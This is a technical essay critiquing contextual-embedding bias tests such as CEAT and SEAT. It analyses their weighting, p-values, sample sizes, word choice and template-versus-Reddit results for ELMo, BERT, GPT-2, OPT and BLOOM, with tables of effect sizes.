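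vᵢ = 1 ÷ (Vᵢ + σ²)

CES = sum of vᵢdᵢ ÷ sum of vᵢ

In the two-draw example, V is about 0.0039 in the first draw and 0.0007 in the second, so W is about 259 and 1,500. Q is 0.77, which is less than N − 1 = 1, so σ² is 0 and the weights equal the W values. The combined effect size is about 1.56. The second draw supplies 85% of the weight, although its flowers and insects lie closer together.

In a meta-analysis, the within-study variance normally measures how uncertain a study's estimate is, so that large, precise studies count for more. CEAT's within-study variance, V, doesn't measure uncertainty about d. If every association score in a draw doubled, d would stay the same but V would quadruple, and the draw would lose weight even though its estimate was no less certain.

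The problem shrinks when the effect sizes vary between draws. If the between-draw variance were 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.3), the two weights would be 10.7 and 11.0, nearly equal. Guo and Caliskan found that effect sizes varied greatly with context, so most of their combined effect sizes are probably close to plain averages. The weights matter more for the p-values, which are calculated from the sum of the weights.

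### Scores for four models

Guo and Caliskan ran the ten standard tests on ELMo, GPT and small versions of BERT and GPT-2, once with sentences drawn at random for each model and once with the same sentences for every model. The table lists the combined effect sizes from the first run, then those from the second.

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 flowers / insects | 1.40 / 1.35 | 0.97 / 0.64 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 0.14 / 0.21 |
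| C2 instruments / weapons | 1.56 / 1.59 | 0.94 / 0.54 | 1.12 / 1.09 | −0.27 / −0.21 |
| C3 racial groups' names | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.31 | −0.11 / −0.10 | −0.19 / 0.09 |
| C4 racial groups' names | 0.15 / 0.23 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.01 / 0.00 | −0.23 / −0.13 |
| C5 racial groups' names | 0.11 / 0.17 | 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.04 | −0.21 / −0.01 |
| C6 male / female names, career / family | 1.27 / 1.31 | 0.92 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.36 / 0.34 |
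| C7 mathematics / arts | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.41 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.23 | −0.01 / −0.14 |
| C8 science / arts | 0.33 / 0.51 | −0.07 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.35 | −0.16 / −0.05 |
| C9 mental / physical disease | 1.00 / 1.01 | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.08 / −0.23 | 0.10 / −0.21 |
| C10 young / old people's names | 0.11 / 0.24 | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.04 | −0.16 / −0.14 |

ELMo and BERT show strong or moderate associations between gender and career or family, and weaker ones for race. With the randomly drawn sentences, nine of the twelve gender scores and eight of the twelve racial scores point in the stereotypical direction, but five of those eight racial scores are below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect.

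The four tests of combined race and gender produced some of the highest scores, and 13 of their 16 results were in the stereotypical direction. In I4, the test words for Mexican American women are traits that people associated with them but not with women or Mexican Americans in general, such as *feisty* and *maids*. ELMo scored 1.51 on this test and GPT-2 scored −0.32.

Guo and Caliskan describe the scores from the two runs as similar, which is true of ELMo, whose scores differ by at most 0.18. But BERT's score on C6 falls from 0.92 to 0.41, and five of the table's 40 pairs change sign. Both runs used the same corpus, so quoting either BERT figure without the other could mislead.

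Guo and Caliskan conclude that ELMo is the most biased of the four models, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. With randomly drawn sentences, the models' averages on the eight tests about people follow the same order, at 0.51, 0.34, 0.10 and −0.06. Guo and Caliskan suggest that the models differ in how strongly context shapes their vectors. If a model's vector for *Emily* changes a lot between sentences, any general association with the name should be weaker.

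GPT-2's results on the two checks make its place in this ranking doubtful. It associates flowers with pleasantness only slightly more than insects, and it associates weapons with pleasantness more than musical instruments. Husse and Spitz later added two newer models, OPT and BLOOM, and found no clear relation between the scores and how strongly context shapes a model's vectors. BLOOM scored close to zero on most tests, but it also scored only 0.08 on the flowers and insects check.

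### What a negative score means

A negative effect size means the association runs opposite to the expected direction. *Global Voices, Local Biases* points out that swapping the two target groups would make it positive.

Guo and Caliskan suggest that some test words occur more often in contexts that go against the stereotype. This could happen on Reddit, where users may well discuss weapons enthusiastically as a hobby.

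Their own results count against this as a full explanation. When all four models received the same sentences, the scores on C2 were 1.59 for ELMo, 0.54 for BERT, 1.09 for GPT and −0.21 for GPT-2. If the comments had presented weapons unusually favourably, the other models' scores should have been lower too. Reading direction can't explain the difference either, because GPT also processes text from left to right.

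GPT-2's crowded vectors are a more likely cause, since its negative score on C2 turned positive when Ono and colleagues corrected for the crowding. Husse and Spitz do not settle whether negative scores come from the contexts or the model, and they call for a sound way to interpret them.

### Template results as single points

Guo and Caliskan regard the template method of Tan and Celis as a special case of CEAT that computes effect sizes for a few preselected samples, which would make each template result one point in CEAT's distribution of effect sizes. For example, Tan and Celis's word-level test gave BERT a score of 0.93 on C3, while CEAT's average for the same test was 0.44 or 0.31, depending on the run. Someone who saw only the template result would think the association was much stronger than it is in most Reddit comments.

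The arithmetic supports this view, since both methods apply WEAT's formula to contextual embeddings. But a template result would be atypical of CEAT's distribution, because random sampling would almost never put all 32 names in each group and every pleasant and unpleasant word into the same few sentence frames. A template test also uses several sentences per word to compute one effect size, while a CEAT draw uses only one.

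The names in a CEAT draw also come from unrelated comments, perhaps one about a birthday and another about a lawsuit. Over 10,000 draws, these accidental differences average out. If people consistently write about the two groups in different ways, that difference stays in the score. Guo and Caliskan intend this, but it means CEAT doesn't isolate what a model associates with the name itself.

### How the sample became a default

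Guo and Caliskan released their code and data, and other researchers soon used CEAT to check whether their own changes had made a model less biased. Most of these studies also used Reddit comments, as part of the CEAT method.

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022), Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues studied distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. They added copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped, and combined the larger model's predictions for the two versions. They then ran C6, C7 and C8 with the official CEAT code, Reddit contexts and the default of 10,000 draws. Unmodified GPT-2 scored 0.326, −0.139 and −0.040. The original run with shared sentences gave 0.34, −0.14 and −0.05, which is so close that both sets of scores probably come from the same sample.

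Gupta and colleagues also had the models continue 10,195 sentence openings about professions. They counted the continuations with male and female wording and divided the smaller count by the larger, so a ratio of 1 means the counts are equal. The table shows the CEAT scores alongside this ratio, averaged over 18 groups of professions.

| Model | Balance in generated text | C6 | C7 | C8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
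| GPT-2, unmodified | 0.561 | 0.326 | −0.139 | −0.040 |
| GPT-2, with both changes | 0.884 | 0.293 | 0.325 | 0.268 |
| Distilled GPT-2, standard | 0.492 | 0.314 | 0.311 | −0.065 |
| Distilled GPT-2, with both changes | 0.901 | 0.532 | 0.352 | 0.260 |

The generated text became much more balanced, but five of the six CEAT scores moved further from zero. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model that generates fair text doesn't necessarily have fair embeddings. That may be true, but GPT-2's results on the two checks make it a poor model for establishing this.

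*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) uses the same method for C6, with 10,000 random sentences from Reddit comments for each word. *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) uses CEAT before and after retraining a model to reduce bias. Its training sentences also come from Reddit, but from a separate set of 2018 comments. Because the training and test sentences share a source, an improvement on CEAT might not extend to other kinds of text.

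Agreement between studies that use the released sample is also weak evidence that a new sample would give the same result. Husse and Spitz drew their own sentences from 2014 Reddit comments and describe the differences from the original scores as marginal. But on C6, their score for GPT-2 was 0.03, compared with 0.34 in the original and 0.326 in Gupta and colleagues' study. The choice of subword can't explain the gap, because the score was 0.02 with the first subword and 0.03 with the last. The cause must be the sentences or some other difference in how the two teams processed them.

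## How many comments a test needs, and what its significance means

CEAT's samples are too large for sample size to explain a gap like the one between 0.34 and 0.03. A full run uses up to 10,000 comments for each word, and Guo and Caliskan got nearly the same scores with a tenth as many draws. Yet BERT's score on C6, the test of gender and career, was 0.92 in one of their full runs and 0.41 in the other. Extra comments reduce only sampling error, which is also the only error that CEAT's p-value covers.

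### Comments, draws and words

Sample size in CEAT can mean the number of comments per word, the number of draws or the number of test words. A full run of C6 has up to 10,000 comments per word, 10,000 draws and 32 test words.

The number of comments and the number of draws are easy to confuse because they are often the same. If a word occurs in at least 10,000 comments, CEAT never uses the same comment for it twice, so 10,000 draws use 10,000 comments. For these words, Gupta and colleagues are right to give 10,000 as the number of draws, and *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* is right to give it as the number of sentences per word.

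The numbers differ for rare words, which have fewer comments than draws, and for SEAT, which has no repeated draws. When Husse and Spitz ran SEAT on Reddit comments, they computed a single effect size from all the comments for all the words.

### What happens with a smaller sample

Guo and Caliskan ran all 14 of their tests on the four models twice, once with 10,000 draws and once with 1,000. They report that every score changed by less than 0.1, and the largest change in their tables is 0.06. They say 5,000 draws also gave similar scores.

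Husse and Spitz varied the number of comments per word instead. They had collected 10,000 for each word but could use only 1,000 in SEAT. To check that this was enough, they repeated experiments with 100 and got scores of similar magnitude. They report no figures for this comparison, and it covers only SEAT, so it is weaker evidence than Guo and Caliskan's tables.

A smaller sample saves a lot of time. Husse and Spitz found that CEAT took about 450 seconds or more on C1, while SEAT took at most about 6. On C6, which has a third as many words, CEAT took 90 to 142 seconds, depending on the model, and SEAT took at most 4. Husse and Spitz ran Kurita and colleagues' probability score only on BERT, where it took 31 seconds on C1 and 10 on C6.

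Computing the vectors for the cosine-based tests also takes time. C1 has 100 words, so collecting 10,000 vectors for each means running a million shortened comments through the model. Using 1,000 comments per word reduces this to 100,000. For a large model, this saving probably matters more than the time spent on the draws.

The smaller sample changed which results were significant. Guo and Caliskan list five results that were significant with 10,000 draws but not with 1,000. For GPT-2, their text names tests I3 and I4, but according to their tables the tests were I1 and I2. I2 uses the same names as I1 but shorter lists of traits.

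| Test | Model | Score, 10,000 draws | p | Score, 1,000 draws | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 racial groups' names | GPT | 0.01 | < 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| C7 mathematics / arts | GPT-2 | −0.01 | < 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| C10 young / old people's names | BERT | −0.01 | 0.016 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| I1 African American women / European American men | GPT-2 | 0.02 | < 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| I2 the same names, fewer traits | GPT-2 | 0.02 | < 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

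All five scores are close to zero, and Guo and Caliskan say they wouldn't expect such small effects to be significant. It is odd, then, that the scores were significant with 10,000 draws. On I1, GPT-2 scored higher with 1,000 draws than with 10,000, but only the score from 10,000 draws was significant.

### Why almost every score is significant

The explanation lies in the standard error, which measures how far the combined effect size would typically vary if a tester repeated all the draws. CEAT computes it from the weights vᵢ of the pooling formula:

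SE = 1 ÷ √(sum of vᵢ)

CEAT divides the combined effect size by its standard error to get z, then uses the normal distribution to find the p-value. The test is two-tailed, so a score can be significant in either direction.

The formula becomes much simpler if the within-draw variance has the same value V in every draw. Let S be the standard deviation of the N effect sizes, and suppose that S² is larger than V. The steps for the between-draw variance σ² then give:

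Q = (N − 1) × S² ÷ V

c = (N − 1) ÷ V

σ² = (Q − (N − 1)) ÷ c = S² − V

vᵢ = 1 ÷ (V + S² − V) = 1 ÷ S²

SE = 1 ÷ √(N ÷ S²) = S ÷ √N

V has dropped out. All the weights are equal, so the combined effect size is a plain average of the draws, with the ordinary standard error of an average. The random-effects model adds nothing in this case. The p-value only tests whether the average over all possible draws is exactly zero.

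Suppose S is 0.4 and the combined effect size is 0.02. With 10,000 draws, SE is 0.4 ÷ 100 = 0.004, so z is 5 and p is about 0.0000006. With 1,000 draws, SE is about 0.013, so z is 1.6 and p is about 0.11. The result is significant only with the larger number of draws, even though the model and the score are the same in both cases.

The value of 0.4 is an assumption, but the published results suggest it is realistic. ELMo scored 0.11 on C10 with 1,000 draws, with a p-value just under 10⁻¹⁹. This corresponds to a z of about 9, an SE of about 0.012 and an S of about 0.4. The same calculation for GPT-2's score of 0.05 on I1 gives an S of about 0.8. S² is therefore about 0.16 for ELMo and 0.64 for GPT-2. V, the variance of differences between average cosines, is usually far smaller (0.0039 and 0.0007 in the invented example with orchids and wasps), so the condition that S² exceeds V should nearly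 always hold.

With S at 0.4 and 10,000 draws, any score further from zero than about 0.01 is significant at the 0.01 level. With a million draws, the threshold would be 0.001. In Guo and Caliskan's main table, 108 of the 112 p-values are below 0.01. In Husse and Spitz's own CEAT runs, 38 of 40 scores were significant at that level, including GPT-2's score of 0.03 on C6. A significant CEAT result is therefore weak evidence that a bias is large enough to matter.

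Guo and Caliskan advise testers to add draws in steps of 500 when a result is close to a threshold. Adding draws makes the score more precise, but it is a poor way to decide whether an association exists. A tester who stops as soon as p falls below the threshold will find too many significant results. With enough draws, any average that isn't exactly zero will become significant.

The standard error is more useful for choosing the number of draws. To estimate a score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, a tester needs about (1.96 × S ÷ 0.05)² draws, where S is the standard deviation across draws. This is about 250 draws if S is 0.4 and about 1,000 if S is 0.8. For most purposes, a test needs fewer than 10,000 draws.

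### Ten thousand draws of the same words

All the draws in a test use the same words. In C6, every draw compares the same eight male names with the same eight female names. The p-value accounts for the choice of comments containing these names, but not for the choice of names, so it doesn't show whether eight other male and eight other female names would give a similar score.

Meta-analyses normally take this kind of uncertainty into account through the sampling variance of d. For two groups with n members each, the usual approximation is:

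variance of d ≈ 2 ÷ n + d² ÷ (4 × n)

When d is near zero, the formula for the variance of Cohen's d gives 0.25 with eight names per group, so the standard error is 0.5. With C3's 32 names per group, the standard error is 0.25. WEAT's d is almost the same as Cohen's d when it is small. CEAT's within-draw variance V has no term for the number of words.

Replacing V with the usual variance wouldn't solve the problem. Guo and Caliskan describe their pooling as a combination of N independent WEATs. Studies in a normal meta-analysis usually have different participants, so chance differences between participants tend to average out. CEAT's draws all use the same words, so a name that is unusual in some lasting way is unusual in all 10,000 draws. If the formula still counted the draws as independent, it would shrink an error of 0.5 to 0.005.

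The true error from the choice of names is probably below 0.5, because part of the spread in each draw comes from the comments, and that part averages out. If lasting differences between the names account for half the variance, the standard error from the choice of names is about √(0.25 ÷ 2), or 0.35, almost 90 times the 0.004 in the earlier example. BERT's score of 0.41 on C6 would then be little more than one standard error from zero, although CEAT gives it a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Reducing this error to 0.1 would take about 100 names per group.

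The published scores do depend on the choice of words. C4 and C5 compare the same European American and African American names but use different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. BERT scored 0.47 on C4 and 0.02 on C5 with randomly drawn sentences, and 0.49 and 0.07 with the shared ones. The other three models' scores differed by at most 0.12 between the two tests.

Husse and Spitz replaced the names in C6 with words such as *man*, *brother*, *woman* and *sister*. ELMo's CEAT score fell from 1.43 to 0.32, and BERT's from 0.35 to 0.20. Using these words changes the test more than swapping in other names would, since *brother* is a family word. But both lists represent the same two groups, and a tester could reasonably have chosen either.

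WEAT's original permutation test accounts for the choice of target words because it shuffles them between the groups. With eight words in each group, the effect size d has to reach about 0.8 before p falls below 0.05. Guo and Caliskan note that CEAT gives significant results for some biases where earlier tests did not. This difference may be due simply to the number of draws.

SEAT has a similar problem when it uses many sentences per word, because its permutation test shuffles sentences rather than words. Using 1,000 comments for each of eight names gives 8,000 items per group, but still only eight names. Husse and Spitz correctly say that 1,000 sentences per word are more than enough for statistical significance, but that significance applies only to the names tested.

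### Critiques of single scores, and an alternative

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, argue that tests like WEAT create false confidence by averaging the cosines before testing them, which throws away information about how many there were and how much they varied. They also consider the usual lists of 5 to 50 words too short.

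To illustrate this, they simulated two groups of eight target words and two sets of eight attribute words. They drew all the cosines at random from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the groups didn't differ. One sample still had an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. When they analysed its individual distances instead of the averages, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups was 0.005 to 0.061 for one attribute set and included zero for the other.

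The example shows that a large d can come from a tiny difference in cosine. But Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak deliberately picked an unusual sample, and any test will flag a few such samples by chance, so the example doesn't show that the permutation test gives too many false positives. Averaging over the attribute words is also reasonable when the question is whether two sets of target words differ, but it leaves out the uncertainty about which attribute words to use, which may explain much of BERT's drop from C4 to C5.

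Their alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates an average distance for each target word and for the whole group at the same time, with a range of plausible values for each. They also add two sets of control words, one neutral and one describing people without stereotypes, so that a tester can see whether a group is closer to its stereotype than to ordinary words about people.

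They applied the model to static embeddings, including one set trained on Reddit text. The ranges were fairly wide. On C7 with the Reddit embeddings, they found no reason to believe there was a systematic difference. On C1, the flowers and insects were somewhat closer to their associated attributes, but the difference from neutral words was very small. Since C1 is supposed to be an easy check, this may mean the model is conservative, or that raw distances are a less sensitive measure than WEAT's differences.

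Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak acknowledge that CEAT computes a distribution of effect sizes, but object that it still standardizes averages and ends with a single number. They didn't run their method on contextual embeddings. In principle, a hierarchical model suits CEAT's data well, since it could estimate variation between words separately from variation between comments.

They also cite Kawin Ethayarajh's 2020 calculation that a tester would need more than 11,903 samples to support a bias estimate on WinoBias, a test of gender bias, with 95% confidence. They compare this figure with the length of word lists. But Ethayarajh's samples are test examples for a classifier, so the figure doesn't apply to words, comments or draws.

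### Two runs of the same test

Guo and Caliskan gave all four models the same set of sentences. If that set was a random sample of the corpus, it should produce about the same scores as any other random sample.

The table compares the change from random to fixed sentences with the change from 10,000 to 1,000 draws. It gives the average and largest difference between the two scores across all 14 tests.

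| Model | 10,000 or 1,000 draws: average | 10,000 or 1,000 draws: largest | Random or fixed sentences: average | Random or fixed sentences: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| GPT | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Results from 1,000 and 10,000 draws differ by about as much as the standard error predicts. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is 0.013 if S is 0.4 and 0.025 if S is 0.8. The differences between random and fixed sentences are far too large to be sampling error. Even if S were 0.8 for BERT on C6, the gap between 0.92 and 0.41 would be about 45 times the standard error of the difference.

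A very small p-value doesn't show that a score would keep its sign with different sentences. GPT-2 scored −0.19 on C3 with random sentences and 0.09 with the fixed set, and both p-values are below 10⁻³⁰. Someone who saw only the first result would conclude with near certainty that GPT-2 favours African American names, while someone who saw only the second would conclude that it favours European American ones. In seven of the 56 pairs, both scores are significant at the 0.01 level but have opposite signs.

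Guo and Caliskan don't explain the gap in BERT's scores, but their other results may help explain it. They also used 1,000 draws to test how career and family words are associated with the names of European American men and African American women.

| Sentences | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Fixed | 1.12 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

Three of the models' scores barely changed, while BERT's fell by more than half. If the fixed set contained unusual comments, the other models' scores should have changed too. A more likely cause is a difference in how BERT processed the sentences in the two runs, such as a different model version or a different way of extracting the vectors. This wouldn't explain the smaller discrepancies in GPT and GPT-2.

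Husse and Spitz's replication found 0.35 to 0.37 on C6, which supports the lower of BERT's two scores (0.41) rather than the higher (0.92). When they describe their CEAT results as only marginally different from the original ones, they are comparing them with the fixed-sentence scores.

A fixed set of words and comments still has an advantage for comparing two models, or one model before and after a change, because some of the set's peculiarities cancel when both results come from it. But the result may depend on that particular set. A tester can find out only by repeating the comparison with a new set, because drawing 10,000 more times from the same comments wouldn't reveal it.

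### Names with few comments

CEAT has to reuse comments for rare names. If a name had only 100 comments, a run with 10,000 draws would use each about 100 times. The average association for that name would be ten times as uncertain as for a name with 10,000 comments, however many draws the tester made. The standard error doesn't reflect this, because it depends on the number of draws, not on the number of different comments.

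Husse and Spitz mention Tanisha as an example of a rare name. It appears in C3 and in the two tests with African American women's names. They suggest that a larger corpus than one year of Reddit might help, but doubt that it would solve the problem. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which a few words are very common and most are rare, so a larger corpus will still contain far fewer examples of Tanisha than of Emily. The score for the less common group of names is then likely to rest on fewer comments, and a single news story or television character could noticeably change it.

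Rare words are an even bigger obstacle for probability-based tests. Husse and Spitz tried to compute Kurita and colleagues' score on Reddit comments that contained both a target word and an attribute word, with at most 18 words between them. After discarding the results that failed because a probability was too small, they had scores for only three of their eight tests, and none of the three concerned race or gender.

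They also tried keeping only words that BERT's vocabulary contains whole. Of the five tests they could still run, C6 kept all its words and the other four lost at least a third of theirs. The two tests on African American women's names had no usable words left. Dropping rare words to make the method work may therefore remove the group that the test was meant to cover.

Finding more comments doesn't help if the model has learned little about a name. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) studied how well models find people, foods and other answers in a passage, depending on how often those answers appear in the pre-training corpus, the text a model is first trained on. Models did best on answers that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. They could do poorly on those that appeared fewer than ten times, especially names and foods in Arabic, and they also had trouble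 with very frequent ones. The study didn't test bias, but it suggests that a rare name's vector may partly reflect how little the model has learned about it.

How rare a name is also depends on the corpus. Ungless and colleagues used 20 African American and 20 European American names in the retraining sentences for *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*. They started with a collection of news commentary, but the African American names appeared in it very rarely. They think this is probably because mainstream news covers African Americans so little.

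They switched to Reddit comments, which contained many sentences for every name, and extracted at least 24,000 sentences for each group of names or attribute words. For a group of 20 names, that is an average of at least 1,200 sentences per name. A tester who ran CEAT on news text instead would face the same shortage.

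## What changes when the same test runs on templates, Reddit and other text

Changing the source of text can change a word's score even when the word is common in the new source. Published results are a poor guide to the size of this effect, because Tan and Celis's template scores and Guo and Caliskan's Reddit scores come from different methods as well as different sentences. Husse and Spitz separated the effect of the text from the effect of the method by running each method on both templates and Reddit comments.

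### Four methods, five models and eight tests

Their four methods were sentence-level SEAT, word-level SEAT, CEAT, and Kurita and colleagues' probability score. They added the smallest versions of two models from 2022, Meta's OPT and the BigScience collaboration's BLOOM, to ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. They ran the three cosine-based methods on all five models and the probability score only on BERT.

Six of their eight tests were C1, C3, C6, C9, I1 and I2. The seventh, an occupation test from Tan and Celis, compares 26 male names with 26 female names, using occupations such as *mechanic* and *nurse* as attribute words. The eighth uses positive and negative traits as attribute words to compare recommended phrases about disability, such as "a person who is deaf", with discouraged ones, such as "a wheelchair bound person". The lists for this last test are rough, with "a normal person" among the discouraged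 phrases and *boyish* among the negative traits.

On Reddit comments, the probability score worked for only three tests. Compared with templates, it rose from 0.09 to 0.20 on flowers and insects, stayed at 0.26 on diseases, and fell from 0.49 to zero on disability. Three scores from one model are too few to support a conclusion, so the comparison depends on the cosine-based methods.

### The coding error in SEAT's ELMo results

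Husse and Spitz first repeated the original experiments and found an error in SEAT's code. The function that runs ELMo takes a list of words, but the code gave it the whole sentence as one string. ELMo therefore treated every character as a separate word, so *This* became *T*, *h*, *i* and *s*. Tan and Celis built on the same code, so their ELMo scores have the same fault. The table compares the published scores with Husse and Spitz's.

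| Test | Sentence-level, published | Sentence-level, corrected | Word-level, published | Word-level, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 flowers / insects | 0.42 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 1.24 |
| C3 European American / African American names | −0.38 | 0.37 | −0.02 | 0.58 |
| C6 male / female names, career / family | −0.38 | 1.38 | −0.10 | 1.41 |
| C9 mental / physical disease | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

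With the error fixed, ELMo shows a strong association between gender and career or family, as it does in CEAT. The error is also a likely cause of ELMo's erratic p-values on the three racial tests. May and colleagues had tried to explain those p-values by the templates or by the use of cosine similarity.

On C6, the smaller BERT model scored −0.34 in May and colleagues' sentence-level test and 1.05 in Husse and Spitz's. Husse and Spitz call the BERT results slightly different and attribute this to their cleaned-up templates and a different version of the model. But a change of 1.39 is larger than most of the differences they later found between templates and Reddit. For GPT-2, the word-level score on C9 went from 0.77 to −0.90, although Husse and Spitz had also revised that test's attribute words. Two teams using templates can therefore disagree about the direction of an association, so the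 comparison between templates and Reddit is only reliable within one team's experiments.

### Templates and Reddit compared

The next table gives the average size of the scores across the eight tests, ignoring plus and minus signs.

| Model | Sentence-level SEAT: templates | Sentence-level SEAT: Reddit | Word-level SEAT: templates | Word-level SEAT: Reddit | CEAT: templates | CEAT: Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
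| ELMo | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.27 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| OPT | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| BLOOM | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Reddit comments lowered the average in 13 of the 15 comparisons, all except ELMo's word-level and CEAT scores. The sentence-level test had the largest relative drops, which makes sense because its vector represents the whole comment, and most of a comment's words have nothing to do with the test word.

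BERT's racial association on C3 shows how much the choice of sentences contributed to the disagreement between earlier studies. Word-level SEAT on templates gave 0.81, and CEAT on Reddit comments gave 0.20. When Husse and Spitz kept word-level SEAT and changed only the sentences, the score fell to 0.22, almost the whole gap. Changing only the method lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.55.

CEAT is poorly suited to templates because it draws one sentence at random for each word. *John* may appear in "This is John" while *Amy* appears in "Amy is there", so the words around the names differ, which removes much of the control that templates are meant to provide. In CEAT, ELMo's score on C6 rose from 0.68 with templates to 1.43 with Reddit comments, but in word-level SEAT it rose only from 1.41 to 1.61. Much of Reddit's apparent effect on this test may therefore come from an unusually low template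 score in CEAT.

The CEAT scores for each test follow, with the template score before the slash and the Reddit score after it.

| Model | C1 flowers / insects | C3 racial groups' names | C6 career / family | C9 diseases | Disability | Occupations | I1 race and gender | I2 race and gender, fewer traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.94 / 1.32 | 0.32 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 1.43 | 0.72 / 1.04 | 0.87 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 1.22 | 0.62 / 1.03 | 0.99 / 1.11 |
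| BERT | 0.97 / 0.72 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.43 / 0.02 | 0.08 / 0.32 | 0.69 / 0.40 | 1.43 / 0.54 | 1.34 / 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | 0.48 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.25 | 0.15 / 0.03 | −0.87 / −0.06 | 0.76 / 0.38 | 0.22 / −0.02 | −0.53 / 0.48 | −0.84 / 0.30 |
| OPT | 1.15 / 0.70 | −0.21 / 0.21 | 0.84 / 0.26 | 0.88 / 0.28 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.73 / 0.35 | 1.01 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.81 |
| BLOOM | 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.07 / −0.04 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.23 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.08 | −0.03 / 0.00 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.42 / 0.16 |

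Switching from templates to Reddit comments changes some scores by a larger proportion than others. For GPT-2, the eight template scores and the eight Reddit scores have a correlation of 0.04, so a tester couldn't predict one set from the other. The correlations for the other models range from 0.40 for ELMo to 0.85 for BLOOM, though eight pairs of scores give only a rough estimate.

Five of the 40 CEAT scores change sign when Reddit comments replace templates. The most striking changes are in GPT-2's scores on the two tests that combine race and gender, which go from −0.53 to 0.48 and from −0.84 to 0.30. GPT-2 appears to associate both groups with the opposite of their stereotypes when the test uses templates, but with the stereotypes themselves when it uses Reddit comments.

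These two reversals depend on how the tester represents words that GPT-2 splits into pieces. Husse and Spitz averaged the pieces. They also report results for the first and last pieces, using word-level SEAT for the templates and CEAT for Reddit.

| Test | Sentences | First piece | Average | Last piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | templates | 0.83 | −0.52 | −0.28 |
| I1 | Reddit | 1.17 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
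| I2 | templates | 0.09 | −0.88 | −0.54 |
| I2 | Reddit | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

With the first piece, both templates and Reddit comments give positive scores. With the last piece, the template scores are negative and the Reddit scores are zero. Only the average gives clearly negative scores for templates and clearly positive scores for Reddit comments. Reddit comments score higher in all six comparisons, so the choice of text affects the score here, but a tester who saw only the averages would overestimate the effect.

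### Why context weakens the scores of some models

Husse and Spitz conclude that the more strongly context shapes a model's vectors, the more its template scores exceed its Reddit scores. The three older models fit this pattern if ELMo is the least sensitive to context and GPT-2 the most. In CEAT, ELMo's average on Reddit is 144% of its template average, BERT's is 53% and GPT-2's is 37%. OPT's is 61% and BLOOM's is 30%, but Husse and Spitz didn't measure how sensitive these two models are to context, so these two percentages can't be used to test the pattern.

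The explanation is plausible, because in these models a word's vector depends heavily on its sentence. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared vectors for the same word in different sentences. In every contextual layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, a single fixed vector for the word could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variance among them. Vectors for the same word are still more alike than vectors for different words, but this similarity is much weaker in a model's upper layers.

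This variation lowers d even if the average association stays the same, because it widens the spread that d divides by. In the earlier example with two flowers and two insects, the gap was 0.10, the spread 0.062 and d about 1.6. Suppose the four words appear in many comments, and each comment shifts a word's score up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.06. The shifts average out, so the gap is still 0.10. But the spread grows to √(0.062² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.086, so d falls to about 1.2. If the shifts are twice as large, d falls to about 0.7. Templates produce smaller shifts because their few frames vary much less than comments do.

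The choice of layers may explain why ELMo behaves differently. Husse and Spitz took BERT's and GPT-2's vectors from the top layer, where Ethayarajh found the most dependence on context. For ELMo they combined all the layers, including the lowest, which represents a word by its spelling alone and so gives it the same vector in every sentence. This keeps the shifts small but doesn't explain why ELMo's scores rise. For the scores to rise, the comments must also widen the gap between the groups, as they would if people wrote about careers more often in comments that mention John than in comments that mention Amy.

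A low Reddit score could therefore mean that the model associates the groups with the attributes only weakly, or that the association is as strong as with templates but varies more from sentence to sentence. Reporting the gap and the spread separately would distinguish the two.

### Subtler biases or more sentences?

Husse and Spitz also report that Reddit comments produce significant results more often, especially in word-level SEAT. They take this as a sign that nuances in real text make subtle biases easier to detect. The table shows how many of the 40 scores for each method and sentence type were significant at the 0.01 level.

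| Method | Templates | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level SEAT | 25 | 25 |
| Word-level SEAT | 28 | 35 |
| CEAT | 39 | 38 |

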